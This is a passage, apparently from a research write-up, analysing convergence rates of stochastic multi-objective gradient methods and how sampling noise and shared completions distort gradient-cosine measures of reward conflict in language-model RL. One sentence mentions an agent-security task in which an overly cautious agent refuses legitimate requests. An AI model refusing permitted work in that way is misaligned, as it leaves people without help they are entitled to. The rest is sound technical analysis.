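where Δ is how much the weighted objective can still rise, L limits how fast its gradient changes as the parameters move, and V_w is the variance of a one-completion estimate of g_w. R is never larger than ‖g_w‖², so the same limit applies to R. A step size η proportional to 1/√T makes both terms shrink as 1/√T. A stationarity theorem for a multi-gradient method therefore doesn't show that the method is better than fixed weights. Only a small conflict-avoidant distance would set it apart, and that is harder to prove.

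### Why the direction is harder to guarantee

The MGDA direction can change much more than the gradients do. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an example with two gradients in two dimensions. For one parameter value, the gradients are (0.99, 0.0995) and (1, 0), and MGDA puts all the weight on the first. Changing 0.99 to 1, an error of 0.01, moves all the weight to the second gradient. The update then changes from (0.99, 0.0995) to (1, 0), a distance of 0.1.

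In general, if the gradients have total size at most G and the error in them has size e, then

‖d̂ − d‖ ≤ 2√(Ge).

Such a map is 1/2-Hölder continuous, meaning that the error enters the bound with exponent 1/2. Huang and Chen's example shows that no larger exponent works in every case. Since the gradient error falls as 1/√B, this bound on the distance falls only as B^(−1/4), and halving the bound takes 16 times as many completions.

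The length of the update is much more stable. For any weights w, replacing the exact gradients with the sampled ones changes ‖g_w‖ by at most e, so the minimum over w also changes by at most e. This property is Lipschitz continuity with constant 1. In the example, the length changes by only 0.005.

The direction is also Lipschitz continuous when the gradients are well separated. For two objectives, Huang and Chen's constant is 1 + 4G²/‖g_1 − g_2‖², which is large only if the gradients are nearly equal. That case is fairly harmless, because every weighted average of two nearly equal gradients is almost the same vector. In the example, either update improves both objectives.

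The MoRe method measures how far apart the sampled gradients are at each step. If they are too close together, it skips MGDA and uses fixed weights. Noise distorts this test, as it does MGDA's weights, by pushing the sampled gradients apart. In the worked example, half the squared distance between the gradients is 3.5, but the sampled value is about 28.5. MoRe would therefore classify the gradients as well separated and keep MGDA's wrong weight of 0.26. MoRe's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that batches grow with the step number, so that the noise eventually disappears.

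### The rates as first published

Papers in this field usually state how many samples a method needs to reach an accuracy ε. Without a subscript, ε is this target and not the noise ε_k. In *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning*, the requirement is that the expected value of R is at most ε. Some results also require a conflict-avoidant distance of order ε, without squaring. Its comparison, leaving out logarithms, is:

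| Method | Samples for R ≤ ε | Samples if the distance must also be of order ε |
|---|---|---|
| SMG | 1/ε⁴ | No result |
| MoCo | 1/ε² | 1/ε¹⁰ |
| MoDo | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁸ |
| SDMGrad | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ |

Reducing ε tenfold multiplies the number of samples needed by 100 for a rate of 1/ε², by a million for 1/ε⁶, and by ten billion for 1/ε¹⁰. The SMG entry applies only to convex losses. MoCo's rate is 1/ε² if the objectives are assumed to be bounded, and 1/ε¹⁰ without that assumption.

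Other papers measure convergence differently, which makes the rates look inconsistent. Chen and colleagues measure stationarity by the length √R and direction by the squared distance. Their T^(−1/4) rate for MoDo's stationarity is equivalent to a 1/√T rate for R, which means bringing R down to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

For non-convex losses, SMG with a batch size proportional to the step number also has a rate, with R falling as T^(−1/4) over T steps. Reaching ε therefore takes about 1/ε⁴ steps, and because T steps use about T² samples, it takes about 1/ε⁸ samples. On these figures, plain SMG looked far worse than the corrected methods.

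### A shorter proof for plain SMG

Chen's note of July 2026 improves SMG's rate for R from T^(−1/4) to about 1/T without changing the algorithm. Chen was preparing homework for a graduate course and asked ChatGPT 5.4 to write out the solutions, expecting the known argument. The model produced a different, short proof, which Chen then checked, corrected and reorganised.

Suppose the gradient of J_k changes by at most L times the distance that the parameters move. A step ηd̂ then raises J_k by at least

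η⟨g_k, d̂⟩ − ½Lη²‖d̂‖².

The projection argument for sampled gradients gave ⟨g_k, d̂⟩ ≥ ½‖d̂‖² − ½‖ε_k‖². If η is at most 1/(2L), the increase in J_k is therefore at least

¼η‖d̂‖² − ½η‖ε_k‖².

The Lipschitz property connects ‖d̂‖ to R. Let e² be the sum of the squared errors ‖ε_k‖² over all K objectives. Then √R ≤ ‖d̂‖ + e, so R ≤ 2‖d̂‖² + 2e², and the increase in J_k is at least

ηR/8 − ¼ηe² − ½η‖ε_k‖².

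If V is the largest of the one-completion variances, ‖ε_k‖² averages at most V/B and e² at most KV/B. Since J_k can rise by no more than some total Δ_k, adding up the increases over T steps gives

average of R ≤ 8Δ_k/(ηT) + (4 + 2K)V · (average of 1/B_t),

where B_t is the batch size at step t. If B_t grows in proportion to t, the average of 1/B_t is about (log T)/T, and the whole right-hand side falls as 1/T apart from the logarithm.

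Chen and colleagues instead compared the sampled direction with the exact one. Under the Hölder bound, the noise term then scales as (V/B)^(1/4), so a batch 10,000 times as large reduces it only tenfold. In the new proof, the same increase in batch size reduces the noise term by a factor of 10,000.

Chen applies the same idea to versions of MoCo and MoCo+ that solve for MGDA's weights exactly at every step. With fixed batch sizes, R falls as 1/√T for MoCo and as about T^(−2/3) for MoCo+. Huang and Chen prove a rate of about 1/T for MoRe, also with growing batches, although Chen's comparison table lists a slower 1/√T. MoRe's rate holds for any setting of its separation test, including one that makes it use fixed weights at every step, which confirms that stationarity depends little on conflict avoidance.

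### Counting completions instead of steps

SMG's 1/T looks better than MoCo's 1/√T, but SMG's later steps use much larger batches. Converting every rate to total samples, and ignoring logarithms, gives:

| Method | Rate for R over T steps | Samples for R ≤ ε | Cost of a tenfold smaller ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1/√T | 1/ε² | 100 times |
| SMG, earlier analysis | T^(−1/4) | 1/ε⁸ | 100 million times |
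| SMG, Chen's analysis | 1/T | 1/ε² | 100 times |
| MoCo, MoDo and SDMGrad | 1/√T | 1/ε² | 100 times |
| MoCo+ | T^(−2/3) | 1/ε^1.5 | 32 times |

For stationarity, MoCo, MoDo and SDMGrad no longer have a better convergence-rate exponent than plain SMG. Only MoCo+ does, and it needs two gradient evaluations per sample.

If ε is known in advance, SMG doesn't need growing batches. It can use a fixed batch size proportional to 1/ε for about 1/ε steps, which again totals about 1/ε² samples. MoCo takes about 1/ε² steps with small batches. Hardware that generates many completions in parallel may well finish SMG's fewer, larger steps sooner.

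Achieving a small conflict-avoidant distance still takes more samples. Under the Hölder bound, reducing the distance to ε requires a batch size of order 1/ε⁴. If the gradients are bounded, about 1/ε steps of plain SMG with such batches would meet both targets, using 1/ε⁵ samples. The exponent is slightly better than in SDMGrad's 1/ε⁶, so the theory doesn't clearly favour the corrected methods here either.

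### What remains at a fixed batch size

Language-model training normally fixes the batch size in advance. The noise term in Chen's bound is then

(4 + 2K)V/B,

and longer training does not reduce it. Dividing by the squared length of the true gradients, which we take to be the same for every objective, turns this into (4 + 2K)ν/B.

For example, with three objectives, batches of 512 completions and ν = 4,032 (the noise scale of GRPO in 200-step HalfCheetah), the residual is 10 · 4,032/512, or about 79 times the squared gradient length. But R can never exceed the squared length of any single gradient, because the minimum is taken over weightings that include putting all the weight on that gradient. The theorem therefore allows a value about 79 times the largest one R can take. The residual falls below one squared gradient length only for batches of more than 40,320 completions, and reducing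 it to a tenth of the squared length requires 403,200.

The bound for MoCo has a residual too, but a smaller averaging rate β reduces it. For constant step sizes, the noise contributes

20KV/(βTB) + 20βKV/B.

The first term comes from the noisy starting values of the tracking variables and the second from the batches that follow. With the same numbers as before, the best choice is β = 1/√T, which makes the total 945/√T times the squared gradient length. This factor is about 30 after 1,000 steps and drops below 1 only after roughly 900,000.

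These are upper bounds, so a large value does not mean that training fails. With a single objective, SMG is stochastic gradient ascent, and Chen's bound leaves a residual of 6V/B. The standard analysis leaves LηV/B, which a smaller step size η can make as small as desired. Chen's residual does not shrink with the step size because the proof allows for noise that opposes the update at every step instead of averaging out.

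With several objectives, part of the residual in the bound can be actual error. In the two-parameter example of Zhou and colleagues, MGDA moved away from the Pareto optimal points on average, and smaller steps would not have helped. MGDA can still come close to a Pareto-stationary point if the weights hardly fluctuate, and a bound of 79 is compatible with either outcome.

### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

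Chen's theorem assumes that every batch comes from the same fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the data, so the distribution changes with every update. This is not a serious obstacle for SMG and MoCo, because their proofs use each batch only at the parameter setting where the method computes its gradients. Fresh completions from the current policy satisfy that condition. MoCo+ evaluates one batch at two parameter settings. With sampled text, this requires importance weights, which its theorem does not cover. The proofs allow any correlation between the errors of different objectives, so every reward can be computed on the same completions.

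The assumption of unbiased gradients rules out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, bootstrapped PPO and completions from an older policy. But the proof for SMG still holds when the estimates are biased, because it uses only the mean squared error of each estimate. Bias adds (4 + 2K) times its squared length to the residual, and larger batches do not remove this term.

The objectives are automatically bounded when rewards lie between 0 and 1, whereas boundedness is a restrictive assumption for ordinary losses. The smoothness assumption is more doubtful. *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* argues that the usual assumptions of a fixed smoothness constant L and bounded gradients typically fail for Transformers. It proves convergence under a weaker condition, which lets the smoothness bound grow with the gradient norm.

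The variance must stay below some fixed V throughout training. This is plausible if completion length, rewards and score vectors are all bounded. But the noise scale rises near the end of training, so a bound that was informative early on can become uninformative.

Optimisers cause a larger mismatch, because all these theorems assume a plain step along the combined gradient, whereas AdamW rescales each coordinate separately. For example, if the exact gradients are (2, −3) and (1, 4), MGDA's update is (1.54, 0.22), which improves both objectives at a rate of 2.42. Ignoring weight decay, AdamW's first step keeps the sign of each coordinate but makes their sizes equal, so it moves along (1, 1). This worsens objective 1 at a rate of 1 and improves objective 2 at a rate of 5. Rescaling can therefore undo conflict avoidance even without noise.

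The number of steps required is a problem mainly for the direction guarantees. According to *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning*, MoCo's analysis needs on the order of K¹⁰ steps for K objectives, and K¹⁰ is 59,049 when K is three. SDMGrad's guarantee uses an inner loop whose length grows as T², where T is the number of steps in the run. A run of 1,000 steps would need a million pairs of batches before each update, up to an unknown constant, which is impractical for training a language model.

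### Theorems for actor-critic methods

*Theoretical Study of Conflict-Avoidant Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence rates for reinforcement learning directly. The method gives each task its own critic and uses the critics' estimates in the policy gradients. One version updates the weights many times per policy step, with double sampling, and the other updates them once.

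The version with many weight updates needs 1/ε⁵ samples per task. It reduces the expected R to order ε + ε_app and the conflict-avoidant distance to order ε + √ε_app, where ε_app is the error of the best critic the method can represent. The single-update version needs 1/ε³ samples to reach the same stationarity, but the conflict-avoidant distance is not guaranteed to shrink.

Most of those 1/ε³ samples go into training the critics, which takes about 1/ε² samples at each of 1/ε policy steps. A method without a critic, such as RLOO, doesn't need the critic-training samples and also avoids ε_app, which can't be removed by adding data.

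The theorems' assumptions differ from the conditions of language-model training. They require critics that are linear functions of fixed features, while PPO's critic is usually a large network that learns its own features. The score of each action must be bounded, and the influence of the starting state must decay exponentially. That last condition suits a robot that acts indefinitely better than a completion that starts from a prompt and ends. The theorems also assume that each task has its own environment and samples.

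Wang and colleagues tested their weight updates on MT10, using soft actor-critic instead of the linear critics in the theory. The success rate was 0.81 ± 0.09 with many weight updates and 0.76 ± 0.11 with one. They conclude that a smaller conflict-avoidant distance gives more balanced results, but the difference in success rate is smaller than either standard error.

### Why fixed weights often do as well

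Chen and colleagues wanted to explain why adaptive weights did no better than fixed weights in several benchmarks. They cite two studies from 2022 with different diagnoses. Kurin and colleagues found that stochastic MGDA reached worse training losses, whereas Xin and colleagues found similar training losses but worse results on new data.

Their explanation is a trade-off between optimisation, generalisation and conflict avoidance, which MoDo's weight step size γ controls. Leaving out constants and the regularising term ρ, their bounds for non-convex losses are

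average of R: 1/(ηT) + η + γ,

average squared conflict-avoidant distance: 1/(γT) + √(η/γ) + γ.

The distance is small only if γ is much larger than the parameter step size η, but γ also appears in the bound on R. The following illustration sets all the hidden constants to 1 and takes T = 10,000:

| γ | η | Bound on R | Bound on squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed weights) | 0.01 | 0.02 | None |
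| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Fixed weights have the best bound on R, and a small distance makes that bound ten times worse.

Generalisation error is the difference between the stationarity measure on the training data and on the population. For non-convex losses, Chen and colleagues bound it at order √(T/n) in units of √R, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of training examples. The bound is the same for fixed and adaptive weights at a given T, but adaptive weights that follow the conflict-avoidant direction need more steps, which increases the bound. With the best choice of T, the error on the population falls as n^(−1/6) without conflict avoidance and as n^(−1/10) with it.

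The contrast is sharper for strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses. Fixed or barely moving weights achieve a rate of n^(−1/2), so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times the data. Weights that move fast enough to approach the conflict-avoidant direction have a bound of only n^(−1/6), and improving that bound tenfold takes a million times the data.

Since these are upper bounds, the comparison offers a possible reason for the benchmark results, not a proof. Huang and Chen's experiment on Office-Home, a set of images from four visual domains, fits it better than an explanation based on noise alone. They report how far accuracy falls behind separate networks for each domain, on average and with standard deviations:

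| Method | Shortfall in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| MGDA with exact gradients | 7.38 ± 0.88 |
| Fixed weights | 4.63 ± 3.47 |
| SMG | 4.42 ± 0.69 |
| MoCo | 3.37 ± 0.69 |
| MoDo | 2.24 ± 0.48 |
| MoRe with growing batches | 1.94 ± 0.69 |

MGDA with exact gradients did worst, and sampling bias can't explain this because exact gradients have none. Conflict avoidance isn't necessarily to blame either, because full-batch training also removes noise that may help a network generalise.

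For language models, the closest counterpart of n is the number of training prompts, because the completions are new each time. If a run uses each prompt once, every batch is a fresh sample from the population and the generalisation term drops out, but the trade-off between a small R and a small conflict-avoidant distance remains.

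## What the cosine between two noisy gradients measures

Whether conflict avoidance is worthwhile depends on how strongly the objectives conflict. The usual evidence is the cosine between two gradient estimates, cos(ĝ_1, ĝ_2), which takes little compute once both vectors exist. If the estimates come from separate batches, sampling noise pulls the cosine towards zero. If they come from the same completions, the noise pulls it towards the correlation between the two rewards, which may have the opposite sign to the cosine between the true gradients.

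### Separate batches

Suppose each objective has its own batch of B completions. Let û_k be ĝ_k rescaled to length one, so that the measured cosine is ⟨û_1, û_2⟩. Because the batches are independent, its average is the inner product of two averages:

E( cos(ĝ_1, ĝ_2) ) = ⟨E(û_1), E(û_2)⟩.

The vector û_k points in a different direction in each batch, so its average is shorter than one. By the formula of Wei and colleagues for a single noisy gradient, its component along g_k averages about 1/√(1 + ν_k/B), where ν_k is the noise scale. If the noise has no preferred side, the other components average out, and

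E( cos(ĝ_1, ĝ_2) ) ≈ cos(g_1, g_2) / √( (1 + ν_1/B)(1 + ν_2/B) ).

The inner product is correct on average, but noise inflates both lengths it is divided by. For biased estimators such as GRPO, the same formula holds with the cosine between the expected estimates μ_1 and μ_2 in the numerator.

As an illustration, take a true cosine of −0.5 and give both objectives a noise scale of 4,032, which Wei and colleagues measured for a simulated runner. With B = 512, each ratio ν/B is 7.875, and the expected cosine is −0.5/8.875, or about −0.056. Other batch sizes give:

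| Batch size | Expected cosine when the true cosine is −0.5 |
|---|---|
| 128 | −0.015 |
| 512 | −0.056 |
| 4,032 | −0.25 |
| 40,320 | −0.45 |

With a noise scale of 30,000, which is plausible for a language model trained on mathematics, a batch of 1,024 gives about −0.02.

A measured cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two objectives are unrelated. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If ν/B rises from 4 to 24 during training, as it may when the true gradients shrink, the measured cosine goes from −0.10 to −0.02 even if the true cosine stays at −0.5. On a plot, this would look as if training had resolved the conflict between the objectives.

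Statisticians have known this effect since 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman pointed out that errors in two tests lower the correlation between their scores. His formula multiplies the true correlation by √(R_1 R_2), where the reliability R_k is the share of the variance in test k that comes from real differences between people. The counterpart for gradients is the share of the expected squared length that comes from the true gradient:

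R_k = ‖g_k‖² / E‖ĝ_k‖² = 1/(1 + ν_k/B).

In the illustration, both reliabilities are 0.113. Spearman's correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by √(R_1 R_2), which here would turn −0.056 back into −0.5. The correction assumes the errors in the two measurements are independent, which separate batches guarantee.

### The same completions

When every reward scores the same completions, the errors are not independent. Writing out the inner product of the two estimates gives

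⟨ĝ_1, ĝ_2⟩ = (1/B²) Σ_i Σ_j A_{1,i} A_{2,j} ⟨s_i, s_j⟩,

with advantages A_{k,i} and score vectors s_i as before. Suppose that the score vectors of different completions are orthogonal and all have the same squared length S. Only the terms with i = j remain, so the inner product is (S/B²) Σ_i A_{1,i} A_{2,i}. Each squared length is (S/B²) Σ_i A_{k,i}² for the same reason. In the cosine, S and B cancel:

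cos(ĝ_1, ĝ_2) = Σ_i A_{1,i} A_{2,i} / √( Σ_i A_{1,i}² · Σ_i A_{2,i}² ).

Advantages with a leave-one-out baseline sum to zero within each group, so the cosine between the two advantage vectors is their ordinary correlation, which can be computed from the rewards alone. A negative value means that completions scoring above their group's average on one reward tended to score below it on the other, but it doesn't mean that the true gradients conflict.

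Real score vectors can't be exactly orthogonal, because then the true gradients would be zero. The information about the true gradients is in the terms with i ≠ j, each of which has an expected value of ⟨g_1, g_2⟩ if baselines are fixed in advance. For one objective with noise scale ν, the expected value of each of these terms is about 1/(1 + ν) times that of a term with i = j. But there are B − 1 times as many of them, so the true gradients begin to have a noticeable effect once B is comparable to ν.

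This can be made precise with the shared-noise covariance C_12. Let κ = C_12/√(V_1V_2), the correlation between the two gradients' errors. When ν is large and the score vectors have equal lengths, κ is almost the same as the correlation between the advantages. If both objectives have noise scale ν, the expected cosine is about

( B/(B + ν) ) · cos(g_1, g_2) + ( ν/(B + ν) ) · κ.

The measured cosine is a weighted average of the quantity of interest and the reward correlation. With ν = 4,032 and B = 512, the weight is 0.113 on the quantity of interest and 0.887 on the reward correlation.

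Reward correlations can be large. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with rewards for accuracy and format. They set the format reward to zero whenever the accuracy reward was not positive, so the two rise and fall together largely by construction. They report that the dependence between the rewards accounted for 34 per cent of the variance of the weighted sum, which implies a correlation of about 0.65.

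If κ were 0.65 in the running illustration, a true cosine of −0.5 would give a measured cosine of about 0.52, and a true cosine of +0.5 would give about 0.63. Both pairs of gradients would appear to agree clearly. The measured cosine for the conflicting pair would turn negative only with batches of more than about 5,200 completions.

Many rewards depend on each other in this way. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) train models to write code with separate rewards for valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors and passing every test. A program can't earn a later reward without the earlier ones. Their reward for fast code is also zero unless the program passes every test, so the speed and correctness rewards will tend to correlate positively even if changes that make programs faster also make them less reliable. In their agent-security task, two rewards trade off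 instead, because an overly cautious agent avoids malicious instructions but also refuses legitimate requests.

The correlation and the true cosine can even be at opposite extremes. Suppose, as an illustration, that one language-model judge gives both scores, and that its random leniency h adds the same amount to each. The rewards are

r_1 = h + 0.2f and r_2 = h − 0.2f,

where f is a feature of the text, such as its formality, and h and f are independent with variance 1. The leniency doesn't depend on the text, so it contributes nothing to either true gradient. Those gradients point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. The correlation between the rewards is (1 − 0.04)/(1 + 0.04), or 0.92, and a small batch would show a cosine close to that.

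No published paper yet appears to state this shared-completion result or compare the gradient cosine of two rewards with their advantage correlation. Several papers provide evidence on the result's two assumptions, that score vectors are orthogonal and that lengths are equal.

### Unequal lengths and shared openings

Longer completions tend to have longer score vectors. *VL Norm* (2025) measured this for individual mathematics questions by sampling 128 responses to a question and computing how far each response's gradient lay from the mean gradient. In the layers examined, the squared distance grew roughly in proportion to the response's length.

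If score vectors are orthogonal but differ in length, the cosine becomes a weighted correlation, in which completion i counts in proportion to ‖s_i‖². In the earlier example with four completions, the helpfulness rewards were 1, 0, 0, 1 and the brevity rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, so the advantages were uncorrelated. Now let the third completion, which was neither helpful nor brief, have four times as many tokens as the others, and therefore about four times the squared score length. The cosine becomes

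(−1 − 1 + 4 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4 + 1) = 3/7,

or 0.43. One long, bad answer makes the two objectives appear to agree. Some training code divides each completion's gradient by its number of tokens. The squared length then falls in proportion to the number of tokens, so short completions count most.

Orthogonality is more doubtful for completions to the same prompt. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) compares pairs of responses that had the same advantage, using a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on two sets of geometry problems. Pairs that shared more tokens had more similar gradients, and the correlation was strong on both datasets. *BPPO* (2026) reports that, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, the update directions from correct completions to a prompt overlapped with one another, as did those from incorrect completions. That analysis kept only the 10 to 100,000 largest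 entries of each gradient, so it doesn't show how close to orthogonal the full gradients are.

Completions that begin with the same tokens have overlapping scores, because those tokens contribute the same vector p to each score. If every completion in a group shares the opening, its contribution to the gradient is p Σ A_{k,i}, which is zero because the advantages sum to zero. But if four of eight completions begin one way and four another, each opening's vector is multiplied by the total advantage of its four completions. The measured cosine then also depends on whether the same opening gets the higher total advantage under both rewards, which can differ from whether the two rewards rank the completions within each half similarly.

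When completions with similar text have similar gradients, the model can learn something general from a few samples, and the true gradient consists of what the gradients of such samples have in common. The advantage correlation therefore approximates the cosine well only when completions have little in common and the batch is small compared with the noise scale.

### When a small cosine has a reliable sign

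PCGrad and similar methods act on the sign of the cosine, and a cosine of −0.056 could easily be a random fluctuation around zero. When the two gradients come from separate batches, the size of these fluctuations depends on how many directions the noise is spread across.

Assume that the noise in both gradients has the same covariance, and let λ_1, λ_2, … be its variances along its principal directions, which add up to V. The effective dimension is

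n = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …).

If the noise is equally strong in 100 directions and absent elsewhere, n is 100. If half the variance lies in a single direction, n is at most 4, even for a model with billions of parameters.

The inner product of two independent noise vectors has mean zero and variance (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)/B², while each vector has an expected squared length of V/B. Dividing shows that their cosine is typically about 1/√n in size. In the running illustration, noise makes up 0.887 of each estimate's squared length, so it moves the measured cosine by about 0.887/√n either side of −0.056. Treating this error as roughly normal, and neglecting the products of signal and noise, gives the following error rates:

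| Effective dimension | Typical error in the cosine | Batches with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.089 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | Almost none |

The same value of −0.056 is therefore nearly worthless as evidence in one case and almost conclusive in another. The sign is reliable when √n is several times larger than ν/B divided by the absolute value of the true cosine. With a noise scale ν of 30,000, a batch size B of 1,024 and a true cosine of −0.5, the effective dimension n would have to be about 14,000 for the sign to be wrong only 2 per cent of the time.

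The neglected products, such as ⟨g_1, ε_2⟩, have little effect if the noise is spread evenly across directions. At n = 100 they raise the error rate from 26 to about 29 per cent. They matter more if the true gradients lie in the noisiest directions, which is plausible because the gradients and the noise are built from the same score vectors. In an unfavourable case at n = 10,000, the error rate could be around 7 per cent.

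Compressing the gradients also adds error. Wei and colleagues reduced each gradient of their 3-billion-parameter language model to 65,536 numbers with a random sketch, which typically changes a cosine near zero by about 1/√65,536, or 0.004. That error is small relative to a cosine of −0.056, but it is about a quarter of the size of the −0.015 expected with a batch of 128.

The corrected magnitude can be imprecise even when the sign is reliable. In this illustration, Spearman's correction multiplies both the measured cosine and its random error by 8.9. At n = 100, the corrected value has a mean of −0.5 and a typical error of 0.79, so a single pair of batches gives almost no information about how strong the conflict is.

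A high effective dimension reduces the noise in the cosine less when the two gradients share completions. Even if the two rewards are uncorrelated in general, their correlation in a sample of B completions typically differs from zero by about 1/√B. For B = 512, this sample correlation shifts the measured cosine by about 0.04, regardless of the number of parameters, so a cosine expected to be −0.056 comes out positive about 8 per cent of the time.

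That figure may be too optimistic. Olaleye and colleagues note that the sampling variance of a correlation can be several times larger for skewed binary rewards than for normally distributed ones, and that completions to the same prompt may count as fewer independent samples. If the variance were four times larger, the error rate would be about 24 per cent. When κ isn't zero, the measured cosine also has a systematic error, so a high effective dimension makes its sign more consistent from batch to batch but not necessarily correct.

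### Simulations of noise and dimension

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) made early use of the cosine as a training signal in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*. To improve a main task, they added the gradient of an auxiliary task only when its cosine with the main gradient was not negative. One objection was that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal, so the cosine might always be close to zero.

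Du and colleagues ran two simulations. In the first, they drew two unrelated random vectors, and the cosine fell quickly towards zero as the number of dimensions grew. In the second, they made two noisy copies of one random vector, which served as the shared true gradient, and the cosine was larger in higher dimensions. They concluded that when the true gradients are aligned, the noise components cancel and don't affect the estimated cosine.

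The attenuation formula shows that the noise cancels in the inner product but not in the two lengths. If the noise in each copy has the same length as the shared vector, the expected cosine is 1/3 in one dimension, where the copies have the same sign two thirds of the time. It approaches 1/2 as the dimension grows, although the true value is 1. In this simulation, the signal and the noise both grow with the number of dimensions, so their ratio stays fixed. It may not stay fixed as a language model gets larger.

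Elsewhere in the paper, Du and colleagues more cautiously preferred a rule based only on the sign of the cosine, arguing that small batches estimate the sign more robustly than the value. That is correct for independent noise in many directions.

Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, simulated a related problem, in which the gradients are exact but the optimiser's output is noisy. The ConFIG method finds an update that forms the same angle with every gradient. In practice, an optimiser with momentum then modifies this update, and the result may no longer improve every objective. They modelled the optimiser's output as the ConFIG update plus random noise of equal strength in every parameter, and counted how often it still had a positive inner product with all the gradients.

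More noise quickly made such conflict-free outputs rarer and brought their average cosine with the gradients close to zero. More parameters made conflict-free outputs more common, but the average cosine stayed low and positive. Here too, adding parameters makes the cosine's sign more reliable but does not keep increasing its magnitude. For large models in the simulation, the lengths of the update and of the noise both grow as the square root of the number of parameters, so the cosine approaches a constant while its random error shrinks.

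However, the simulation overstates the benefit of size because its larger models have less conflict to avoid. Each simulated gradient is the sum of a fixed-length component along a shared axis and a random vector that gets longer as parameters are added. Half the objectives point one way along the axis and half point the other way. At a conflict strength of 0.9, the cosine between two opposed gradients is about −0.45 with 100 parameters but only about −0.01 with 10,000.

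Hattler and colleagues also tested a correction that zeroes every coordinate of the optimiser's output whose sign differs from that of the ConFIG update. It kept the output conflict-free in nearly all cases once the model had more than about 200 parameters. But the correction relies on knowing the exact ConFIG update, so if the gradients were noisy, it would align the output with a noisy target.

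### What a wrong sign costs

For PCGrad, a false conflict from separate batches is almost harmless. The projection removes a share of the gradient's squared norm equal to the squared cosine. At a cosine of −0.056, it removes 0.3 per cent and turns the gradient by about 3 degrees. But with noisy gradients, PCGrad also does almost nothing about a real conflict, whereas with exact gradients and a cosine of −0.5 it would remove 25 per cent.

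A noisy cosine can do more harm when a rule uses it to switch a gradient on or off. Du and colleagues tested such a rule on small grid worlds, where an agent learned from rewards and from imitating a teacher. When the teacher had been trained on a slightly different task, the agent averaged 3 points after 10,000 steps with the rule, compared with about 1 point when it learned from rewards alone or simply added the two gradients. When the teacher was perfect for the task, both the on-off rule and a version that scales the teacher's gradient by the cosine did worse than adding the gradients. Du and colleagues attribute this to noise that makes it hard to measure whether the tasks fit. They computed each cosine from a single sample of the policy gradient.

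As an example of this loss, suppose the true cosine is +0.5 and the noise is as in the running illustration, with n = 100. The on-off rule discards the helpful gradient in 26 per cent of steps. The scaled version multiplies the gradient by the measured cosine, or by zero if the cosine is negative, and so keeps only about 7 per cent of the gradient on average.

In their Atari experiments, Du and colleagues replaced the single measurement with a running average of the cosine and switched off the teacher when that average fell below a threshold of 0.01 or 0.02. Averaging makes the sign more reliable, but it doesn't undo the attenuation. If ν/B were above 24 for both gradients, a true cosine of 0.5 would average less than 0.02, and the teacher would be switched off under the higher threshold.

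False conflicts caused by shared completions can also distort PCGrad's update. Suppose the true gradients are orthogonal, but the rewards trade off across completions and the measured cosine is −0.6. PCGrad then removes 36 per cent of each gradient's squared norm. If the two estimates are equally long, the update keeps the direction of the plain average. If ĝ_2 is twice as long as ĝ_1, the update becomes proportional to 2.2ĝ_1 + 1.3ĝ_2, which gives objective 1 about 1.7 times the weight of objective 2.

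MGDA's weights can be badly wrong even when the measured cosine has the right sign, because noise inflates the measured lengths of the gradients. In the worked example with gradients of norm 1 and 2, noise changed the measured cosine from −0.5 to about −0.04 and MGDA's weight for objective 1 from 0.71 to 0.26. Reversing the sign of that small cosine would only lower the weight to 0.25, so nearly all the error in the weight comes from the inflated lengths.

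A large positive cosine can affect MGDA even more, because MGDA drops the longer estimate once the cosine reaches the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. With a measured cosine of 0.65, the size of the reward correlation in the tool-calling runs, MGDA would drop the longer estimate whenever the shorter one was at most 65 per cent as long, even if the true gradients conflicted.

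## How to measure gradient conflict, and whether it predicts results

The plain cosine is a misleading measure of conflict between two objectives because it also depends on the noise in their gradients. Sampled completions can give better estimates if the calculation multiplies only gradients whose errors are independent. The formulas below follow from the sampling model used so far, not from a published protocol.

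### Inner products without shared noise

A test for conflict only needs the sign of ⟨g_1, g_2⟩, not the gradients' lengths. Take two independent batches and compute both rewards on each. Let ĝ_1 and ĝ_2 be the estimates from one batch and ĝ′_1 and ĝ′_2 those from the other. As in double sampling, the average

½( ⟨ĝ_1, ĝ′_2⟩ + ⟨ĝ′_1, ĝ_2⟩ )

has the expected value ⟨g_1, g_2⟩.

This ignores all the pairs of completions within each batch, most of which are also independent. Suppose that a single batch has P prompts, and let h_{k,p} be the gradient estimate for reward k from the completions of prompt p alone, so that ĝ_k is the average of the h_{k,p}. The inner product ⟨ĝ_1, ĝ_2⟩ is then an average over all pairs of prompts, and only the pairs of a prompt with itself contain shared noise. Leaving these out gives

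U_12 = ( P²⟨ĝ_1, ĝ_2⟩ − Σ_p ⟨h_{1,p}, h_{2,p}⟩ ) / ( P(P − 1) ).

If the prompts are independent draws, U_12 is an unbiased estimate of ⟨g_1, g_2⟩, even though both rewards score the same completions. It uses about twice as many pairs as an estimate that splits the batch into two halves, so it has half the variance when noise dominates.

The sum has to exclude every pair of completions from the same prompt, including a completion paired with itself, because completions of the same prompt are not fully independent. A program can process the prompts one at a time, keeping a running sum of the gradients for each reward and a running total of ⟨h_{1,p}, h_{2,p}⟩, without storing all P gradients.

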